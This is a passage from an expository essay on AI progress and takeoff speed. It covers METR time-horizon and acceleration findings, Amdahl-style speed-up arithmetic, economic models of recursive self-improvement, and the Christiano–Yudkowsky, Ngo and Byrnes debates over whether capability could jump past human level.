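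METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though the data there were weaker. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The length of the horizon varied much more across areas than its growth rate did. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes elsewhere. The growth rate is useful for forecasting, but whether machines are now in the near-human period depends on the length of the horizon.

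### Engineering and judgement

The clearest divide in the results of 2026 is between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Developers train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. This training is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

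METR's November update includes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

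In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two strong but unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and each paper's authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question.

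Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach. But the design avoids two weaknesses of other tests, which either use narrow problems with checkable answers or rely on overstretched peer reviewers. The result is also very similar to METR's, since in both cases the models could do technical work but were poor at deciding what work was worth doing.

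How agents compare with people can also depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value until spending reaches that amount, after which the person is. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. It let each agent spend up to $10,000 per run, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

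The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best agents might therefore already be better than people at this task on a budget of $1,000, but worse on a budget of $10,000.

AI does worse on real work inside AI companies than METR's time horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart to the newest models give figures more than thirty times as long. Part of the difference comes from whose work is timed. A field expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Naam says a large gap remains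 even after accounting for this. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, but he says the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

AI ability is also uneven within a single company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models.

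### Three readings of the evidence

Some people believe that the period is over, at least by their own definition. Dean Ball's claim about Claude Opus 4.5 is one example, and Aguirre's "human-competitive" grade is another if the standard is the average person. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing everything a software engineer does, from start to finish. The early end of that range has passed. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

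Others think machines still lack something important. Cotra, who disputed Ball's claim, thought in early 2026 that agents had probably not yet reached the entry edge in AI research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and considers this a fundamental problem. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their claim is harder to test now because developers also train models on images and by trial and error.

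The experiments of 2026 suggest that in AI research, machines have entered the near-human period and not yet left it. They can do all the engineering in a six-day project, which brings them close to human ability in an important part of the job, but they have not matched human researchers because they make no headway on the research question itself. On short, self-contained programming tasks, models have probably passed the typical professional who is new to the problem. There is much less evidence about work that depends on social judgement or long experience of one workplace, since few benchmarks test it.

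A third group rejects the single scale on which such judgements depend. Mitchell describes scholars who see language models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries or markets. These give people access to what others have learned, and it makes little sense to ask whether a library has reached human level. Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan add that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work. The library comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits an agent that spends six days writing and running its own experiments, but the warning about benchmarks applies to both.

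Radiology illustrates that warning. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. That same year, a Google system matched specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs. Mitchell writes that ten years later, AI had replaced no radiologists and there was a shortage of them.

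## Could AI that helps with AI research make the period brief?

AI that helps with AI research helps improve its own next version, unlike a program that helps radiologists read scans. Most arguments for a short near-human period rest on this feedback loop. Whether they succeed depends on how strong the loop is while machines are still worse than people at some parts of AI research.

### From Good's machine to ordinary assistants

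The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965, in a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

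Good's argument begins with a machine already far above human level, so we can't tell from it alone how long machines will take to match people. But the loop can start with a machine less capable than a person. A model that takes over some of a laboratory's coding frees its researchers for other work, so the next model arrives sooner. As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Progress can therefore accelerate while machines are below human level, which would shorten the near-human period.

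This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Under the broadest definition, RSI began years ago.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even full automation may not lead to an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or some part of the process can't go any faster. Each obstacle can be expressed as a simple formula.

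### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose that AI does a share f of the work in a research project and does it s times as fast as people would. People do the rest at their old speed. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI automates a fraction f of the work and does that part s times as fast as people, a project that used to take one year takes (1 − f) years of human work plus f/s years of machine work. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating 80% of the work makes research about 3.6 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it about 6.9 times as fast.

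| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most because they come to take up most of a project's time. When AI does 95% of the work at 100 times human speed, the 5% that people still do takes up 84% of the project's time. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, but giving it the remaining 5% would make the project about six times as fast.

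This is why it matters that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering but made no headway on the research questions. If choosing and interpreting experiments takes a fifth of a researcher's time, perfect automated engineers could make research at most five times as fast. But by the same formula, research would double in speed well before parity, once AI did 56% of the work ten times as fast as people.

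Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The low figure would be right if progress comes from a long series of small, laborious steps, and the high one if people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would support. As long as people do a fifth of the work, the difference is fairly small, with research going 2.1 times as fast under the low figure and 5 times as fast under the high one. The difference becomes large only when people have almost nothing left to do.

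The same essay suggests how the automated share might rise. Because small differences in ability compound in complex tasks, AI can go from incompetent to highly competent at a task within a single generation of models. It then becomes competent at progressively harder tasks. The last of these is complex, novel work that needs several layers of planning, which is also where a better mind would make the most difference. So we should expect modest speed-ups for much of the near-human period and larger ones near its end.

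Machines also have advantages that don't depend on intelligence. They don't get tired, and a team of AIs can copy the one member who understands a particular part of the project. Second Thoughts guesses that such advantages might make AI several times as productive as people of equal intelligence and experience. If so, an AI slightly less able than a researcher could still get more done, at least on tasks it can do.

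The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out the time people spend checking the machines' work and treats research as a fixed list of tasks, though a laboratory with cheap labour might choose different experiments. Waiting for scarce computing power also counts as part of the time that AI doesn't shorten. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

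### When faster research keeps getting faster

A single doubling of research speed would halve the time left before parity. The period would shrink much more if each improvement led to a larger one. Economists study this with a model of innovation in which A is the level of software and R is the research effort of people and machines together. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The model is

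growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so R may rise in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if λ/β is above 1, falls if λ/β is below 1, and stays constant if λ/β is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential.

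The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. At a ratio of 2, doubling the effort doubles the software twice, which quadruples the machine workforce, and the cycle repeats on a larger scale. If the ratio is one half, each round adds less than the one before.

The loop can accelerate despite diminishing returns if λ is larger than β. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That would make β positive, but not necessarily larger than λ.

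Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio from two growth rates. In their preferred figures, the efficiency of AI software and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary. But in the studies they collect, yearly software progress ranges from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the ratio ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1. Part of this spread arises because some studies cover only the first stage of training and others cover all of it.

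The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has produced less progress than estimated, and the true ratio is lower. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether fully automated research would accelerate or slow down.

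### The 15% test

During the near-human period people still do much of the research, so better software doesn't raise research effort one for one. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three numbers, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- The return to research, which is the ratio λ/β and which they set at 1.
- The response of research effort to AI capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence.
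- The response of AI capability to better software, which they estimate at about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for performance on many benchmarks.

The unknown number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

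Past progress falls short of this. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. They conclude that the loops "are not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

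The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The two estimates may be closer than they look. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and using those figures instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

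Neither calculation is strong evidence. In METR's note on the economics paper, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, while the test depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect this value to rise with capability, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The speed-up formula also implies such a rise as the automated share grows.

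AI's improvement of AI could become self-sustaining while machines are still well below human level, or long after they have passed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes when this happens using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is the extra research productivity that an improvement in AI produces, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. It isn't tied to human-level ability because it depends on the whole process of research and development, including the people involved.

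Burtsev also shows that even a strong loop takes time, because an improvement takes effect only after developers have trained, tested and adopted the next model. If the reproduction number is R and this cycle takes τ years, gains can't compound faster than ln R / τ per year, however quickly the research goes. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double. The self-amplifying phase can also end by itself if problems become hard enough, so a burst of rapid progress might stop short of parity.

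### Davidson's three-year estimate

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses the feedback loop to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do 100%. His median estimate is about three years.

The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The most important inputs are how much effective compute developers need to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less they need for one that can do 20% of them. Other inputs set how quickly spending on chips and research can grow and how much progress the research yields. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research,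 which makes effective compute rise faster.

As a simplified example, suppose that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, developers would close the gap in about three and a half years without any acceleration. If AI doubled the average growth rate over the period, they would close it in less than two. In this model, a takeoff can therefore be short either because the gap is small or because AI greatly speeds up AI research.

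The starting point is hard to observe. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described an eight-person human resources team whose work two people could do with an AI assistant. The reader wondered whether this meant that AI could do 75% of the jobs or that it made each person four times as productive. By the speed-up formula, these are the same if the AI's share of the work takes almost no time. The reader also expected the other six people to move to different work, in which case employment figures would not show the change. Davidson's thresholds avoid this problem because they concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, but nobody can measure that from payroll records.

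Davidson's takeoff overlaps with the near-human period, whereas Bostrom's begins when that period ends. Davidson's takeoff probably starts before the near-human period, because a machine that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks isn't yet close to human ability across cognitive work. If his median is right, the near-human period should last less than three years.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

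Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote all the code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and that from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code by themselves, sometimes whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person has grown eightfold.

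That 80% shouldn't go into the speed-up formula, because writing code is only one part of AI research and among the easiest to hand over to AI. More code per person also doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, which is a closer test of the judgement that agents have lacked. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. If this is right, AI is already making progress on some of the last tasks left to automate. Agents may have failed at open research questions because these are harder than deciding what to do next in a project already under way.

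OpenAI's spending shows how much its researchers now rely on agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Higher spending doesn't prove that research went faster, but the company presumably wouldn't pay so much for agents it found useless.

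All these figures are self-reported, and the companies have a commercial interest in them. Self-reports of productivity are also unreliable because people may not notice when a tool slows them down. In METR's 2025 trial, AI made experienced software developers less productive. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is a good reason not to take a fourfold gain on trust.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

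The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data on models, training and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

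The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Rodriguez adds that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

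Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. METR itself gives two further reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

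Outsiders can't easily check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an independent judgement based on Anthropic's own scores. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

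Three unreleased models are important to the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Naam argued in September, before METR's report, that there was no sign of acceleration yet. He may have read the public data correctly and still been wrong about Anthropic.

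Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers than METR did. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Both numbers could be true under the speed-up formula. If the work that staff do 12 times as fast is 55% of what determines the pace of progress, the overall pace doubles.

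These findings soon made Anthropic's own assessment outdated. Under the company's safety policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models hadn't reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed little catastrophic risk.

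On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this declaration with the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before. According to the technical report, Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but the declaration is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

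### Would the acceleration continue?

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, and the 15% test is about whether progress would accelerate if such inputs were held constant. Burtsev argues more generally that a developer can progress quickly without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can amplify itself for some time before anyone sees the pace change. Telling whether the loop sustains itself requires knowing how much each new model adds to research, and Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that might show this.

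A compounding acceleration would shorten the near-human period much more than a steady doubling would. Suppose that machines would need ten more years to reach parity at the old pace. At a constant doubled pace, they would need five. If progress started at twice the old pace and its speed then doubled every year, they would need a little over two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

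One reason to doubt that the pace will keep rising is that agents may be using up the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. A new agent may bring a burst of progress that fades once it has made all the improvements it can. Faster progress then requires agents that can make harder improvements, and the evidence that agents are gaining this ability is mixed. In his November article, Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

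The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks much of AI research similarly rewards great persistence on many accessible problems. The analogy is good for the parts of AI research that a computer can score. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and the analogy is less useful for predicting when it will.

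Cunningham and colleagues consider a self-sustaining acceleration more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. It requires only the skills that improve algorithms, so AI could become far better at those while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Even within AI research, the gains could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's share to almost nothing would roughly halve the total computing power needed, but further gains would then require AI to improve the other process.

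Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, likewise argues that superintelligence in every field would not necessarily follow soon after AI research is automated. The same doubt applies to human-level performance across all cognitive work. Better research could eventually produce models that learn unfamiliar jobs quickly, and progress in a few fields would then spread to others. Until then, a strong feedback loop in AI research could end the near-human period within a few years in software and mathematics, but not in work where success is slow or difficult to judge.

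## Could capability jump past the human level?

A feedback loop in AI research would shorten the near-human period, but machines would still pass through every level of ability. Some researchers instead expect machines to jump from well below human level to well above it, perhaps within a single training run. They give three separate arguments, based on human evolution, existing computing power, and the possibility of a better method that nobody has found yet.

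### What separated people from chimpanzees

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The main difference is that the human brain is three or four times as large. It grew in many small steps, but the resulting difference in ability is large enough that only humans have travelled to the Moon.

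The supplement explains this as a threshold effect, like the one in a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons. If each leads on average to 0.99 new ones, about 43 remain after a thousand rounds, but if each leads to 1.01, there are about 21 billion. A small, smooth change in the uranium can thus determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. Similarly, steady growth in METR's time horizons doesn't rule out a jump in what AI can achieve in the world.

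Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether AI has one. A model only three or four times as large as today's might cross it, or developers might need a new architecture and a decade of research. AI may also lack something people have always had, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and may improve abruptly once developers add it.

The growth in model size is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which size alone is enough to produce a jump. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equal to five or six steps the size of the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved enormously, but none of these steps produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. The comparison is loose because parameters aren't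 neurons.

### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a review by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes it at length. Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and a talent for technology or for passing on knowledge did little to help with that. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, so it only weakly favours culture, which benefits whole groups. For millions of years, evolution could therefore have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. Once such abilities began to matter for survival, they improved quickly.

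One defender of this reply compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast because she already knows a lot of mathematics. A record of her progress would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. Christiano thinks that developers, unlike evolution, select for usefulness at every step, so if some ability makes AI much more useful, they will try to get a crude form of it early and then improve it.

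Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) adds that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concludes that someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that this system will already transform the world. His economic test of this "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Christiano doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, and gives it about a one-in-three chance according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

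In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of something usually comes first but denied that it has nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Likewise, no currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so growth could look normal until a far more capable system arrives.

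Bitcoin is a poor guide to AI because a currency is worth little until many people accept it, whereas one company can profit from a slightly worse AI model whatever others use. Yudkowsky's point about evolution is stronger. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans from something like a chimpanzee without many genetic changes, which suggests that some small changes to a mind bring very broad gains. Christiano's reply explains why those changes came late in evolution, but it doesn't show that developers will find them early.

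### How Ngo weighs the exchange

Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be only 15%. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considers the argument speculative and only a small part of the evidence.

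He then considers why other species lack advanced culture. His rough credences for the main explanation are:

- 40% that culture isn't very useful to a species with weaker general and social skills.
- 45% that it would be useful, but that evolution doesn't select for it directly.
- 15% that it is too complex for such a species to acquire.

Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's reply well. The others suggest that minds themselves have thresholds, since culture becomes useful or possible only once other skills are good enough.

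The accuracy of copying might create such a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1 / (1 − p) learners, including the first to get it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore let a species accumulate far more knowledge. A reader of Ngo's review objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill might then become teachable suddenly while the number of teachable skills rose gradually.

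On the second claim, Ngo notes that researchers also overlook things. For example, the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it directly. They might instead train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, much as abilities that evolved for survival also let humans do science. Progress since then supports this worry, because developers have improved AI's coding and mathematics much more than its research judgement.

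Even so, a footnote in Ngo's review gives the best reason to expect gradual progress. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't. AI can therefore become useful long before it can do a whole job, and its value can rise smoothly as people need to do less of the work.

Some writers use human evolution to argue for a "sharp left turn", a sudden surge in AI capability. Evolution slowly built the human capacity to learn, and human learning then progressed much faster than evolution had. Training might similarly create something inside an AI that gains ability faster than training can add it. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also concedes that the two cases differ in an important way, because AI has had some knowledge of language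 and science from the beginning. If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they learned to accumulate culture, language models have already had most of that benefit.

### Computing power that is waiting for a better mind

An overhang is unused capacity that lets capability jump once developers find a missing piece. Training a large model takes many chips, and the same chips can run copies of it afterwards. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and one copy of a new model needs eight. The developer could run 12,500 copies at once. If each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do the work of 125,000 people. Adding another copy would require only free chips, whereas a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.

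According to Ngo, the size of the jump depends on whether ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out progress even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an idea has more effect when more computing power is available, so finding it late makes the jump bigger. He guesses that AI research has moved from substitutes towards complements, because researchers now rely less on building expert knowledge of each field into their systems and more on methods that use large amounts of computing power.

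We can express such jumps in years of growth in training compute, which has been increasing at least fourfold a year. An idea that makes compute ten times as effective therefore puts developers less than two years ahead of the trend. If the same idea were found later, when compute was much more plentiful, and made it a thousand times as effective, it would put them five years ahead. Either jump could skip much of a near-human period that would otherwise last only a few years. Pausing training while chip production continued would add to the overhang.

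The weakness of the argument is that copying and speed are available before parity. A system slightly worse than a person can also run on 100,000 chips, and its speed can make up for some of its mistakes. Much of the apparent overhang would then be in use before human-level AI arrived. Capability would jump only if the earlier system were nearly useless at the job, however many copies ran, because it lacked an ability that speed and numbers can't replace. Complex planning might be such an ability.

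The philosopher Max More made a related objection in a 1998 discussion of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of a sudden "singularity". More had no doubt that AI would reach human level but didn't think superintelligence would follow immediately. He argued that speeding up a human-level mind doesn't give it better ideas, and that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make people smarter. He thought a few fast minds would change little, while millions working together would bring swift progress but no sudden jump. Great increases in intelligence, in his view, might take years, decades or even centuries.

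More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weak, because they can't copy a colleague's brain or test thousands of changes to it. But his point about experiments still holds, because extra copies of an AI researcher would compete for the same chips for their experiments. An overhang large enough to staff a laboratory many times over might therefore not make its research many times faster.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

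The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence and that another kind of AI will get there suddenly. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks runs a single learning method across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into a fairly small genome. Without any change to that design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

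Once researchers find such a method, Byrnes expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. The overhang would then be enormous, because the world would already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of these systems. Once the method clearly matters, he estimates that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, and a single training run might be enough.

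Byrnes expects the passage to be this short because the new method wouldn't learn by imitation. Language models quickly became useful by copying human writing, but he thinks this also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out language and ideas largely for itself. Until it could, it would look like a toy, and investors would ignore it because language models did everything better. By the time it reached human level, researchers would already have solved the hard problems, and further training would take it higher. He compares it to AlphaZero, which also started from scratch.

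Byrnes expects the transition past the human level to be short even without the research feedback loop. He thinks a system good enough to redesign itself would already be good at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the transition further.

On his view, the near-human period would end suddenly, but not necessarily soon. Language models could stay just below human level for decades while researchers looked for the new method, and progress in language models wouldn't show how close the researchers were to finding it.

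Critics question both the simplicity of the method and its suddenness. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one parameter and takes one byte to store, a model of the same size needs 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card has. Byrnes could answer that a good method needs far fewer parameters than the brain has connections, but nobody has shown this. Another critic points out that several alternatives perform about as well as the usual language model architecture but no better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But these architectures may share a limitation that a quite different method would not have.

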